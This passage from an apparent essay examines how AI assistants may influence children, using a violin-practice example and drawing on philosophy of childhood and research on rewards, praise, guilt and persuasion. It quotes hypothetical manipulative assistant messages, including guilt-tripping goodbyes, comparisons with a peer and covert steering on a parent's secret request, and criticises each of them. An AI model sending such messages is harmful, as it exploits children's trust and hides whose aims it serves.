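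The girl gets some of her standards from the assistant and others from her orchestra, her grandmother and her friends, and she can judge the assistant by what she learned from them. A lonely child is least able to do this because she has few other people to learn from, and she may also rely on the assistant most.

### The open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", a set of moral rights that derive from the autonomy rights of adults. A child can't exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them by closing off choices before she is old enough to make them. Darby (2013), for example, argues that circumcising a boy for non-medical reasons violates this right because he can't reverse it when he grows up.

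Feinberg's approach avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on what the child will later approve of. But every upbringing rules out some options. Time spent on the violin can't be spent on football, and a girl who takes up the violin at 16 will probably never play as well as one who started at 6. Feinberg suggested that adults should go along with the child's natural preferences and tendencies. That helps less when an assistant has encouraged some of those tendencies for years, and critics doubt that "natural" can mean much more here than "genetically inherited".

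In connection with genetic selection, *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports that philosophers still disagree about what would threaten an open future. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that children have no distinctive right to one. In his view, the justified claims people make in the name of that right rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

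The idea of an open future also has a weakness as a way to sort the six messages, because it concerns which options a child ends up with, while manipulation is mostly about method. The timed prompt might well leave the violinist with more options, since a good violinist can always stop playing. The idea does identify one option that an assistant should not interfere with, her ability to reconsider the assistant itself. If the assistant steered her away from friends and adults who criticise it, she would lose the people most likely to help her reconsider it.

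### Schapiro's account of childhood

Schapiro's earlier article, *What Is a Child?* (1999), starts by observing that treating someone like a child is wrong unless she really is one. It means, roughly, acting "as if her life is not quite her own to lead". Schapiro thinks the usual justification, that children choose badly, can't be the basic one, because adults who choose badly keep the right to choose.

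Schapiro argues instead that a child's choices are not yet fully her own. An adult has a settled point of view from which she accepts some of her impulses and rejects others, while a child is still building one. Adults may therefore overrule the child, but her opinions have what Schapiro calls consultative force, which means that adults must take them into account.

This authority is conditional on adults protecting the child's interests and helping her become able to govern herself. As far as possible, they must also present their rules as applications of principles she could one day adopt as her own, even if she can't follow them yet.

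So Schapiro's account suggests asking whether the child could adopt the principle behind the influence, rather than whether she will approve of it later. The reminder does well by this test, since many musicians make it a rule to start with the hard part. The principle behind the timed prompt is to ask people for things when they feel too low to refuse. Someone might arrange for others to do that to her, but hardly anyone would accept it as a general rule for how others may treat her.

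The account still leaves adults a lot of discretion. Schapiro accepts that they can be entitled to keep the whole truth from children, especially about matters that might frighten them, so a father who doesn't mention that the concert hall seats 600 has done nothing wrong. PLATO's commentator objects that many people over 21 are still "in search of themselves" and that some people under 17 are not. This seems right about individuals, and it suggests treating the change from consultative to final authority as gradual, and faster in some parts of life than in others.

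Schapiro adds that only full persons can govern children in the right way, because only they can act on principles and so show a child what that is like. Current language models can state a principle and apply it fairly consistently, so this requirement may be less of an obstacle than it would have been in 2003. But an assistant is not one of the adults her argument gives authority to, so any authority it has over the girl comes from her parents or her school.

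### If all upbringing shapes a child's standards

Parents face the same problem, since they choose a child's school, religion and bedtime stories, and start years before any assistant does. If we distrust approval whenever someone else shaped the standards behind it, we must also distrust a grown woman's gratitude to her mother. A sceptic could conclude that all upbringing is manipulation.

A parent who can't rely on his daughter's later approval can still point to his reasons, his methods and how she was doing at the time. He can't avoid shaping her standards to some extent, but that doesn't excuse the influence he could have avoided. A father might teach his daughter to apologise by explaining how her brother feels, or by refusing to speak to her for two days. Both methods shape her standards, but most people can tell them apart, even if they would disagree about some cases in between.

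Parents and teachers also work under conditions that an assistant mostly lacks, including accountability. A 25-year-old can ask her father why he made her practise as a child, and a court can remove a child from a parent who treats her badly enough. A teacher answers to the school and to parents. An assistant can produce an explanation when she asks, but the company may have replaced the model by then, and nobody can hold the old model to what it said. Her family could sue the company, but only if somebody had noticed the problem.

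Parents also live with the results. If nightly practice makes the girl miserable, her mother sees it and is affected by it. Software that counts practice sessions would still record the week as a success.

Other people may also object when an adult manipulates a child. A grandmother may overhear a guilt trip, and a teacher works in front of a class. Conversations with an assistant are usually private. Teenagers have good reasons to want that privacy, but it also means that nobody else is there to object.

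A good violin teacher wants the pupil to practise without being told and eventually to manage without lessons, but a company that charges monthly for an AI assistant loses a customer when the child no longer needs it.

These are differences of degree. Some parents isolate their children, and some teachers cling to talented pupils. A school could run an assistant whose messages teachers review and whose prompts stop once a child has formed the intended habit. That assistant would have a better claim to a child's trust than one run by a company alone, though teachers would still have to do the reviewing.

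### When children recognise persuasion

A child can't assess an influence that she hasn't noticed. Most of the research on when children notice persuasion is about advertising. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that children under about 4 or 5 don't consistently tell commercials from programmes. Most children under 7 or 8 don't recognise that a commercial aims to persuade them, and in one study fewer than half of 8-year-olds did. Practice doesn't seem to help, since children who watch a lot of television do no better than others their age.

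A child who knows that an ad is meant to sell something must also realise that its message is biased and that she should discount it. Wilcox and colleagues found far less research on when children understand this than on when they recognise that ads are meant to sell.

Later work suggests that children come to understand the persuasive intent of advertising well after age 8. Packer, Croker and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities*, reviewed 38 articles, mostly about food ads. They distinguish *selling intent*, the aim of getting people to buy, from *persuasive intent*, the aim of changing what people think of a product. In an Australian study of a McDonald's commercial, only 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds understood persuasive intent. In a Belgian study of a games console ad inside a cartoon, 1% of 7- to 9-year-olds and 12% of 10- to 12-year-olds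 did. Much of the gap between 40% and 12% is probably due to how each team asked and how well the ad blended in, so neither figure can be generalized to all 11-year-olds.

Children who recognise persuasion can still be influenced by it. Packer and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that advertising improved attitudes to the brand or product by about 0.4 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.64). The effect appeared in children up to 12 and in teenagers. Seven studies tested whether young people who understood advertising better were less affected by it, and five found that they weren't. One of those five, among the more reliable in the review, covered ages 13 to 18. The studies varied a lot and most had some risk of bias, but they give little support to the idea that children are safe once they know what an ad is for.

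In one explanation that Packer and colleagues discuss, a child resists an ad only if she notices it, understands it, is able to resist it and wants to. A girl who likes her assistant may notice and understand an ad from it but not want to resist.

Warnings can help if they are specific enough. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, telling children that an ad was trying to manipulate them made them want the product less, while telling them that it was trying to sell something did not. The warning worked mainly by making them feel sceptical, not by improving their understanding. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment in which a chatbot argued about policy issues. Disclosing that the source was an AI left the average attitude shift at about 13 points, while disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade cut it to 6.3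 points. People who received the second warning still moved about half as far as the others.

Children probably find it harder to recognise persuasion from an assistant than from a commercial. Packer and colleagues report that children understood digital advertising less well than television advertising, and that children who were more absorbed in a branded game were less likely to notice its commercial content. American regulators restrict "host-selling", in which a character from a children's programme also appears in the ads during it, because this makes it especially hard for young children to tell the programme from the ads. When an assistant helps a child with fractions and then asks the child not to leave, the help and the persuasion likewise come from the same source.

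### At 6, 11 and 16

Jayathilake and Ma describe a framework that links stages of child development to how children understand AI. Until about age 6, children treat an AI as a social peer. From about 6 to 12, they understand what it is useful for but not how it works, and after that they can begin to reason about the underlying computing. These ages are rough, and a tired 16-year-old can respond to a chatbot much as a small child would.

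A 6-year-old who hears an AI assistant say "I'll be lonely if you stop now" may believe it. If she then agrees to stay, her agreement is almost no evidence that the message was acceptable. Adults have to judge that for her, but they should still take her distress seriously, because a child can be upset by something she can't explain.

The 11-year-old violinist knows that a request to practise is meant to get her to practise, because the goal is explicit. She is much less likely to work out why it came on Sunday, or to realise that the company might gain from her coming back. Adults can give real weight to what she says about the goal, and to her view of a method once someone has explained it in words she understands, but they shouldn't treat her consent to the method as final.

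A 16-year-old can usually understand the explanation and turn the prompts off. If she refuses something minor, like practice reminders, her refusal should normally settle the matter. Her approval is harder to assess because its weight depends on how long she has had the assistant as well as on her age. If she installed it last month, she can judge it by standards she formed without it. If she has confided in it since she was 11, she reasons better than she did then, but the assistant has had five years to influence the standards she applies.

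### What a parent can authorise

Parents may be able to settle the question by deciding for the child, but their authority to do so needs a justification. Noggle observes in *Special Agents* (2002) that the relationship between parent and child would count as paternalistic oppression if both were adults, and he lists a duty to promote the child's interests as part of that relationship. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties parents' rights to the child's best interest and concludes that custodial parents have significantly fewer rights than people generally think. If either view is right, there are some things a parent can't permit an assistant to do.

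A mother might ask the assistant to remind her daughter to practise the violin at five o'clock each day, and tell her daughter that she has done so. This is well within her authority, since she could insist on practice herself and a reminder is milder. Because the girl knows who asked for it, she can argue with her mother about the hour or about the violin. But the mother's request covers only the reminder, so it wouldn't allow the assistant to switch to "Lena has already practised today". Even if the mother had asked for that comparison, it would still work by frightening her daughter, and the mother has no authority over what the assistant does with information about Lena.

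Suppose a father dislikes his 16-year-old daughter's best friend and is unhappy that his daughter has lost her religious faith. He asks the assistant to make the friend seem less appealing, to bring up religion in a favourable light, and to keep the request secret from her. He is entitled to try to influence both her friendship and her faith by arguing with her, telling her what worries him about the friend and inviting her to services. The law allows parents to do much more than that. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should hear from the children themselves. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats the case as one in which a 15-year-old was denied the right to decide about her own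 education.

The secrecy is wrong regardless of how much authority the father has. His daughter thinks she is getting an outside opinion when she is getting his. She can't answer his reasons because she doesn't know they are his, and she may have told the assistant things about the friend that she would never have told him. The method also fails Schapiro's conditions, because it does nothing to help her decide for herself whom to trust and it rests on a principle he could not present to her openly.

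No interview study in this area has asked parents directly about the father's request, but *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It is based on 26 interviews in the United States, five of them pilots. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology read real conversations between young people and characters on Character.ai, an app for talking to artificial characters. Parents worried about characters that undermined the values they taught at home. Participants also objected when a character encouraged a young person to lie to their parents, and one compared the line "Don't tell anyone" to grooming. Another said that young people, as well as parents, need to know how a character's designers want it to lead the conversation, a rule the father's request would break.

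One participant suggested that when a sensitive subject such as gender comes up, the AI could ask, "What does your family think?" This would allow the father's views into the conversation without the assistant presenting them as its own. Participants recognised that in some families an honest answer could put the teenager at risk.

Parents and experts disagreed most about what the assistant should report. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as emergencies, and one wanted to hear about "even the most minor conversation". Experts generally wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, because they expected constant monitoring to destroy trust. The study included eight parents, too few to show how common either view is. Yu and colleagues also cite an analysis of children's reviews of parental control apps, in which 76%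 of the reviews gave one star. That fits the experts' prediction, but children who are content with such an app have less reason to review it.

Parents can also use an AI without handing the conversation over to it. In *Adapting AI to the Moment*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) first worked with eight parents, then watched 21 parents use an AI tool while talking with their children, aged 6 to 8. The tool could suggest a sentence for the parent to say, or join in when the conversation stalled. The eight parents differed on how much the tool should do on its own, but they consistently wanted the final decision about which functions to use. When a mother reads out a suggested sentence, her child may not know where the words came from, but the child knows who is speaking, and the mother is responsible for what she says.

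The father's case is harder if the friend is dangerous, for example an adult posing as a teenager. He may need to act before he explains, and he might reasonably keep some facts from his daughter for a few days while he talks to the police. But he can still block the contact and tell her he has done so. Secretly changing how she feels about the friend would be slower and leave her no better at spotting another dangerous contact.

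## What research on children shows about rewards, praise and pressure

Even if a mother has the right to allow stickers and compliments, she still has to decide whether they are good for her daughter. A sticker might weaken the girl's interest in the violin even when it is offered honestly, and a guilt trip might get her through the concert. Psychologists have run experiments on such questions since the early 1970s, nearly always with a human adult giving the reward or praise.

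### From pressure to reasons of one's own

Much of this research uses *self-determination theory*, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts that behaviourists explained what people do by external rewards, and had trouble explaining play and exploration, which happen without any. Deci and Ryan distinguish *intrinsic motivation*, which is doing something out of interest or enjoyment, from *extrinsic motivation*, which is doing it for a separate result.

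Few children enjoy repeating one bar 20 times, so the theory also describes how extrinsic motivation can become a child's own. It distinguishes several kinds:

- *External*: the violinist practises to get a sticker or to keep her tablet.
- *Introjected*: she practises because she would feel guilty or worthless if she didn't. Nobody is pushing her any more, but she still feels pushed.
- *Identified*: she practises the hard bar because she wants to play at the concert and can see that this will help.
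- *Integrated*: practising also fits with the other things she cares about, such as playing with friends.

Deci and Ryan call the move down this list *internalisation*. A child doesn't have to pass through every stage, and she can have several of these motives on the same evening. An assistant can't distinguish them by counting practice sessions. According to the theory, the motives have different effects later, when the stickers stop or a performance goes badly.

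On this theory, internalisation goes better when the people around a child meet three needs: competence (feeling able to do the thing), autonomy (acting for reasons one accepts, which is compatible with taking advice) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). *Autonomy support* means motivating a child by giving reasons, offering choice and acknowledging feelings. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) applies the three needs to tutoring, where a good tutor points out small successes and leaves the student some decisions.

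### The promised award

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known experiment on rewards in 1973. They watched children aged about 3 to 5 at a nursery school and picked 51 who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back on a classroom table, but no certificates were offered. Children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got the surprise.

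So the harm came from promising the certificate, not from giving it. Lepper and his colleagues thought the children had looked back at their own behaviour and concluded that they drew for the award. Another explanation, from self-determination theory, is that a promised reward feels controlling. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025), mention a third, that drawing without a reward is a letdown after drawing with one. All three predict roughly the same result here.

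Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999. Their main measure was how long people kept at an activity once they were free to stop. The last column below gives the difference from people who got no reward, in standard deviations. The violin examples are added for illustration.

| Reward | Violin example | Effect on later free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for doing the activity | A sticker for each session | −0.40 |
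| Promised for finishing it | A sticker for getting to the end of the piece | −0.36 |
| Promised for doing it well | A sticker for playing the hard bar in time | −0.28 |
| Unexpected | A surprise sticker after a week of practice | About 0 |
| Positive feedback | "The hard bar was in time tonight" | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 means that about two-thirds of the unrewarded people spent longer on the activity than the average rewarded person. Rewards had a much smaller effect on how interesting people said the activity was, at −0.15 for the first kind of reward. Tangible rewards tended to do more damage with children than with university students. Positive feedback also helped children less, and its effect on their free choice was close to zero.

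Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a much more favourable view of rewards in 1994, from 96 experiments. Deci and his colleagues objected that they had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and that rewards can't undermine interest in a task people already find dull. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and a colleague analysed the two kinds of task separately. They found that rewards increased free-choice motivation on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, tangible rewards lowered motivation when people expected them and they were only loosely tied to how well people did. Rewards tied to the level of performance raised motivation or left it unchanged. Deci's group found that these rewards lowered it, and this is the main disagreement that remains.

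The dispute was bitter, but both sides found that promising a child a sticker for each practice session, regardless of how well the child plays, is harmful when the child already enjoys the activity. This kind of reward matters most here, and even the 1994 review had found a small negative effect for it.

It is less clear how much this applies to months of violin practice. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, nearly all of these experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, and Lepper's team chose the half of the children who were keenest on the pens. Violin practice is slow and often dull, and people do it for the sake of something else. In a lecture reported in *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*, Lepper himself suggests first asking whether intrinsic motivation is relevant at all, which it may not be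 for a chore like taking out the garbage.

### Rewards outside the laboratory

Rewards look better in longer trials in everyday settings. *The effect of digital rewards on the motivation of children* (Graichen, Stingl and colleagues, 2025) describes two such trials. In one, 422 children got stickers, praise or nothing for tasting a vegetable they disliked, and both the stickers and the praise still had an effect three months after they stopped. In the other, about 8,000 schoolchildren received tokens worth 25 cents for eating fruit or vegetables at lunch. The share eating vegetables doubled, and it was still above its starting level two months after the tokens ended. But repeated tasting makes children like a food even without rewards, and most of these children had little liking for vegetables that rewards could have reduced.

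Graichen and colleagues ran a trial with 254 children aged 3 to 6 in three Finnish day-care centres. Screens above the washbasins showed how to wash hands, and in one centre dancing animals appeared if the child soaped and rinsed until the instructions ended. Soaping time in that centre rose by 63% while the animals were available, and stayed 19% above its starting level after the researchers removed them. This suggests that digital rewards don't always leave children less willing to do a task than they were before.

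The study doesn't show that the animals did any lasting good. In the centre with instructions alone, soaping time rose by 49% and then fell back to where it began. It also fell over the same weeks in the third centre, which had no screens. After adjusting for that fall, the researchers found almost identical lasting gains of 1.68 seconds with the animals and 1.65 seconds with instructions alone. Each condition had only one centre, so even those figures could reflect a keen teacher in one building. The sensors recorded washbasins rather than individual children, so nobody could check whether the children who had most enjoyed washing their hands lost interest.

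Bardach and Murayama argue that both sides can be right at different stages. A reward can get a child to start something, and then the learning itself becomes rewarding, because each thing she learns raises new questions and makes the next step easier. Once that is happening, an outside reward may interfere. For the violin, this would mean giving stickers in the first weeks and fewer once she can play a tune she likes. The proposal is sensible, but it comes from a narrative review, and Bardach and Murayama call for more research on how one kind of motivation turns into the other.

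### Praising the child and praising the work

Praise is also a reward, but it contains a judgement, and children draw conclusions from it. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six studies of American fifth graders, who are mostly 10 or 11. In the basic design, each child solved some puzzles, and the experimenter said the child had done very well. The experimenter then told some children that they must be smart, told others that they must have worked hard, and said nothing more to the rest. The children next tried a much harder set, on which they all did badly, and then a third set as easy as the first.

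After the first set, about two-thirds of the children praised for being smart preferred tasks that would show off their ability over tasks they would learn from, compared with fewer than one in ten of those praised for effort. After failing, the children praised for being smart enjoyed the puzzles less, gave up sooner and did worse on the third set than on the first, while those praised for effort improved. When the children reported their scores to a child they didn't know at another school, 38% of those praised for being smart exaggerated, compared with 13% of those praised for effort.

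*The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited* (Corpus and Good, 2020) explains the pattern by what the child infers: if success meant that she was smart, failure must mean that she is stupid. The wording matters too, since "You are good at math" describes a lasting trait, while "You did that well" describes one occasion. Andrei Cimpian and colleagues tested this difference in 2007 with 24 four-year-olds. Children told they were "a good drawer" were more discouraged when they later made a mistake than children told they "did a good job drawing".

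Attempts to repeat the main result have had mixed success. In 2019 Yue Li and Timothy Bates reported three studies of 624 schoolchildren in China, some of them modelled closely on Mueller and Dweck's procedure. Praise for intelligence had little or no effect on the children's performance after failure. The difference could be cultural, since Chinese children may interpret "you're smart" differently, or Mueller and Dweck may have overestimated the effect. The evidence is too weak to tell parents that praising a child's intelligence once will make her lie about her marks. Advice to comment on the work rather than on the child still has better support than the opposite advice.

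Praising effort isn't safe at every age, either. In BOLD's *What praise is most motivating for kids?*, the psychologist Julia Leonard points out that the effect of the same kind of praise depends on age. A 6-year-old usually takes "you worked so hard" as a compliment, but Jamie Amemiya and Ming-Te Wang argued in a 2018 review that a 15-year-old may take it as a hint that she lacks talent, particularly if the task was easy.

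### "Incredibly beautiful"

Eddie Brummelman and colleagues study *inflated praise*, which is praise with an extreme word such as "incredibly" added. In a 2014 experiment, 240 children aged 8 to 12 at a Dutch science museum copied a painting by Van Gogh. Each then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing beautiful, called it incredibly beautiful, or didn't praise it. Afterwards the children chose what to copy next from a mix of easy and hard pictures. They would make mistakes on the hard ones but also learn more.

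Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less likely to choose the hard pictures, and children with high self-esteem more likely. Brummelman argues that praise such as "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard, and a child who doubts herself expects to fall short of it next time. In the same article, adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably to cheer them up.

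*Parental praise and children's exploration*, a 2022 experiment, had parents praise 8- to 12-year-olds who were learning a movement task in virtual reality. Modest praise ("You did well!") led children with lower self-esteem to try more new movements after a failure, but inflated praise did not. Modest praise slightly reduced exploration among children with higher self-esteem. The effects were small, and parents praised each child only once.

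The evidence on longer-term effects is only correlational. In a study published in 2017, Brummelman's group filmed 120 families at home and then followed them for a year and a half. Children whose parents used more inflated praise later had lower self-esteem. The praise may have caused this, or the parents may have inflated their praise because they saw their children's self-esteem falling.

### Guilt, shame and conditional affection

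The developmental psychologist Brian Barber distinguished *behavioural control*, which means setting rules and keeping track of where a child is, from *psychological control*, which means steering the child through guilt, shame or withdrawal of affection. In his questionnaire, published in 1996, young people report whether a parent is less friendly when they disagree, brings up their past mistakes, or keeps trying to change how they feel. In his surveys of American pre-teens and adolescents, those who reported more psychological control also reported more depression, while those whose parents kept track of them got into less trouble.

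These findings are correlational, and the same child often reported both the parents' behavior and their own distress, so a depressed teenager may judge her parents more harshly. Martin Pinquart's 2017 meta-analysis of about a thousand studies found that psychological control predicted later distress, and that distress also predicted more psychological control later. Better evidence of the harm will be hard to get because it would be unethical to assign parents to shame their children.

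In 2004, Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Deci studied a milder method called *conditional regard*, in which parents show more affection when the child does what they want and less when she doesn't. They asked Israeli university students how their parents had behaved over schoolwork, sport, helping others and controlling emotions. Students who remembered more conditional regard tended to behave as their parents had wanted, but they also described a feeling of inner compulsion, brief satisfaction after success, shame after failure, and resentment towards their parents. In self-determination theory's terms, their motivation had stopped at the introjected stage.

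This evidence is also correlational, and it relies on adults' memories of childhood. Roth and colleagues later surveyed Israeli ninth graders about two forms of conditional regard separately. Withdrawing affection was associated with resentment and giving up on schoolwork. Giving extra affection for good results looked less harmful, but it was associated with a feeling of compulsion and a narrow focus on grades. This would surprise many parents, since giving extra affection looks like ordinary praise.

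In an experiment, Brummelman and colleagues (2014) asked 247 pupils aged 11 to 15 to write for a few minutes. Some wrote about people who accepted them whatever they did, while others wrote about people who accepted them only under certain conditions, or about an unrelated topic. When school reports came out three weeks later, pupils with poor marks felt less ashamed and thought less badly of themselves if they had written about unconditional acceptance. This is causal evidence, but only for the effect of a reminder of acceptance, not of years of living with or without it.

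The sad goodbye resembles the guilt that Barber measured, and a parent who made the comparison with Lena every evening would probably score high on shaming. The research suggests that such messages do get children to practice, but that the practice depends on feeling bad.

### Giving reasons and choices

Experiments on autonomy support have used children close to the violinist's age. In 1987 Wendy Grolnick and Ryan asked 91 fifth graders to read a textbook passage. They told some to expect a graded test, told others to expect questions that weren't a test, and didn't ask the rest to learn anything. Both groups who expected questions remembered more facts than the third group. But the children who expected a grade felt more pressure, found the passage less interesting and understood its main ideas less well.

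Adults can also enforce a rule without controlling the child in this sense. In 1984 Koestner and colleagues had 44 first and second graders paint a picture, some of them under rules about keeping the paints tidy. One version of the rules appealed to what good boys and girls do. The other included the reason for the rules and an acknowledgment that it is sometimes fun to slop the paint around. Children who heard the second version went on painting longer in their free time than those who heard the first, and about as long as children who had no rules.

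In the largest trials, researchers trained teachers. Sung Hyeon Cheon, Johnmarshall Reeve and Ik Soo Moon (2012) randomly assigned 19 Korean physical education teachers to receive training in autonomy support either immediately or later, and followed 1,158 of their students for a semester. Observers who didn't know which teachers had been trained saw a difference in how the two groups taught, and the trained teachers' students reported more engagement and a greater sense of choice. Most of the student outcomes were self-reported, and the researchers have a stake in the theory. But random assignment makes the result stronger evidence than any survey of parents.

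Critics often object that autonomy is a Western preference. In 1999 Sheena Iyengar and Lepper gave word puzzles to American children aged 7 to 9. Anglo-American children worked longest on puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked longest when they believed their mothers had picked the puzzles. Both groups worked less when an unfamiliar experimenter had chosen for them. Self-determination theorists reply that a child who trusts her mother's choice can make it her own. That fits their definition of autonomy, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A child might see a machine that chooses for her as acting for her mother or as a stranger, and her motivation could depend heavily on which.

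### An appeal to teenagers' own values

Lessons about health rarely change what teenagers eat. In 2016, Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues tested a different approach with 536 eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) in Texas. Some students read an exposé of how food companies engineer junk food to be hard to stop eating and market it to small children. It presented healthy eating as a way to resist manipulation by adults and stand up for people the companies exploit. Other students read ordinary health material or something unrelated to food. The next day, at what looked like an unconnected event, the students who had read the exposé chose snacks and drinks with less sugar than the others did.

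In a second, longer trial of 362 eighth graders, published in 2019, some students also defaced food advertisements on a tablet to make them "true". Over the following three months, boys who had done this bought 31% less junk food and sugary drink in the school cafeteria than boys who had received the ordinary health lesson. Girls' purchases didn't differ between the two lessons. Perhaps neither lesson worked on them, or both did for different reasons, since a lesson that mentions calories can also play on girls' worries about their weight.

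The lesson may itself have been manipulative. The researchers picked independence and justice because teenagers care about them, not because they are the main reasons to avoid sugar. The trial was double-blind, so neither the students nor their teachers knew what it was testing. It is also odd for adults to try to get teenagers to eat as adults want by telling them to resist adults.

Under most of the definitions compared earlier, though, there is little reason to call the appeal manipulative. If the claims about the companies are true, they give a teenager a reason to distrust the product, and she can check them and disagree. She already held the values the lesson appeals to, so her approval isn't just a product of the lesson. The aim was kept secret for the experiment, but a teacher could use the same material openly. The disclosure test would settle more of this and would be easy to run.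 One group could be told beforehand, "We're telling you this because teenagers hate being pushed around, and lectures about health don't work." If the effect vanished, that would show it depended on hiding the aim.

An appeal to independence can also be used in a worse way. Suppose the violinist's assistant has noticed that she hates being told what to do, and writes, "Your mum thinks you won't practise without a reminder. Prove her wrong." Bryan and Yeager's students learned something about the food, but she learns nothing about the violin from this message. It may also be untrue, and it makes her mother the opponent.

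### The star and the praise, again

The star may not be manipulation, but if the girl already likes playing, it is one of the riskier kinds of reward. A surprise sticker or one for the hard bar would be less risky. If she hates scales, a few weeks of stickers for practising them will probably do little harm and may get her started. The assistant shouldn't make her play the violin to earn something better, such as ten minutes of a game. According to the lecture report on Lepper's work, having to do one activity to earn another makes the first less attractive to a child and the second more attractive.

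Giving stickers may also have the unintended effect of making the giver more believable. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, showed 162 preschoolers videos of one teacher who rewarded other children and another who gave neutral feedback. When the two teachers then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, the preschoolers tended to believe the one who had given rewards, although giving rewards doesn't show that a teacher knows what things are called. If an 11-year-old responds similarly, an assistant that hands out stars for practice may become more believable on unrelated subjects, such as Lena or bedtime.

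"You're incredible, I'm so proud of you" has several features that these experiments give reason to avoid. It praises the girl rather than her playing, it is inflated, and she gets it whether or not the hard bar went well. *Improving Automated Feedback Systems for Tutor Training in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) describes a course that teaches human tutors to give praise that is sincere, earned, specific and immediate, and not to repeat stock phrases until they lose their meaning. "You slowed down before the hard bar, and this time it was in tune" would meet these criteria. But the assistant has to hear her play to say it honestly, so better praise requires more observation.

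The second half of the message raises a separate problem. If the assistant says it is proud of her every evening, she learns nothing from it, but if it says so only when she practises, it has started to use conditional regard. A good teacher mostly avoids this dilemma by basing her comments on how the child plays and staying friendly regardless. An assistant could do the same and leave out the pride.

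### When a machine gives the praise

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from studies in which people praised or rewarded children. There is little direct evidence on machines, and most of it doesn't involve the kind of assistant the violinist has.

*Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues, 2026) compared praise from a 30-centimetre robot with praise from a person. The researchers analysed 58 toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, each of whom tried for two minutes to put discs on a stick that the discs couldn't fit. Every ten seconds the robot or the person said something like "You're working hard", whatever the child was doing. Toddlers kept trying for about five seconds longer with praise than without it, and the researchers found no difference between the robot and the person. The effect was small and only just statistically significant, and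 the study was too small to show that robot and human praise work equally well. A human operator controlled the robot's movements.

*Encouraging classroom activities for children using avatar robots* (2025) reports that 29 children's average score for learning motivation rose from 10.4 to 10.8 after nine days with a robot in class. The robot praised the children, but it also called them by name and encouraged them to give opinions. The figures also only compare the same children before and after, so the praise may not have contributed to the rise. In *Deception detection in educational AI* (2024), a robot running generative AI encouraged 22 Japanese middle-school students. Many agreed that it motivated them, whether it had a human face or an anime one, but the study had no comparison group encouraged by a human teacher.

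Language models have been tested in a better trial, though it studied feedback rather than praise. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues gave some of 459 German tenth graders a model's comments on their English essays and gave the rest no comments. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) also describes this trial. The comments improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, and students who received them reported more motivation and more positive feelings. Because the other students received no comments, the trial doesn't show whether a teacher's comments would have helped more.

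Adults seem to hear praise from machines differently from praise from people. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students compared a tutor they took to be human with one they took to be an AI. Four said the human motivated them more, and one of them credited "the human connection thing". But five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, and one said she could make mistakes in front of the AI without being judged. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang found across five studies that shoppers preferred praise from humans but took flattery better from robots. The shoppers thought a human who praised them meant well and a human who flattered them wanted something, but they didn't think the robot had a motive.

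An 11-year-old could easily make the same inference about her assistant, but she could be wrong, because the company behind it may well have a motive. Younger children may take the assistant's praise as they would a person's. Adults who work with vulnerable children, interviewed for *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), expected children to find a robot's praise insincere if it came too often. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it on children.

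The research on guilt and conditional affection is the hardest to apply to AI assistants. A child needs her parents' love and can't replace it, which is presumably why its withdrawal hurts so much. Coldness from an assistant might matter much less to her. But she can talk to it at any hour, and a lonely child may come to care a great deal about whether it seems to approve of her. No experiment has settled this, and one that tried to make children feel an assistant's disapproval for months would be hard to defend.

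University of Chicago's *How Chicago Robot Tutors Are Teaching SEL Effectively* describes a school study in which robots taught social and emotional skills. Some robots talked as if they had feelings and a personal history, while others spoke factually about being robots. The factual robots did as well or better. A violin assistant could probably drop "I'm so proud of you" without becoming much less effective, although teaching someone about emotions differs from getting them to practise.

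A machine that helps a child may do so only while it is present. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and Fan, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had a commercial social robot at home. Some families kept the robot and the others had it removed. The children who kept it were less anxious, but those whose robot was removed improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and empathy. The sample was small and the parents knew which group they were in. Still, a company that looked only at how much the children used and enjoyed the robot would have missed this result.

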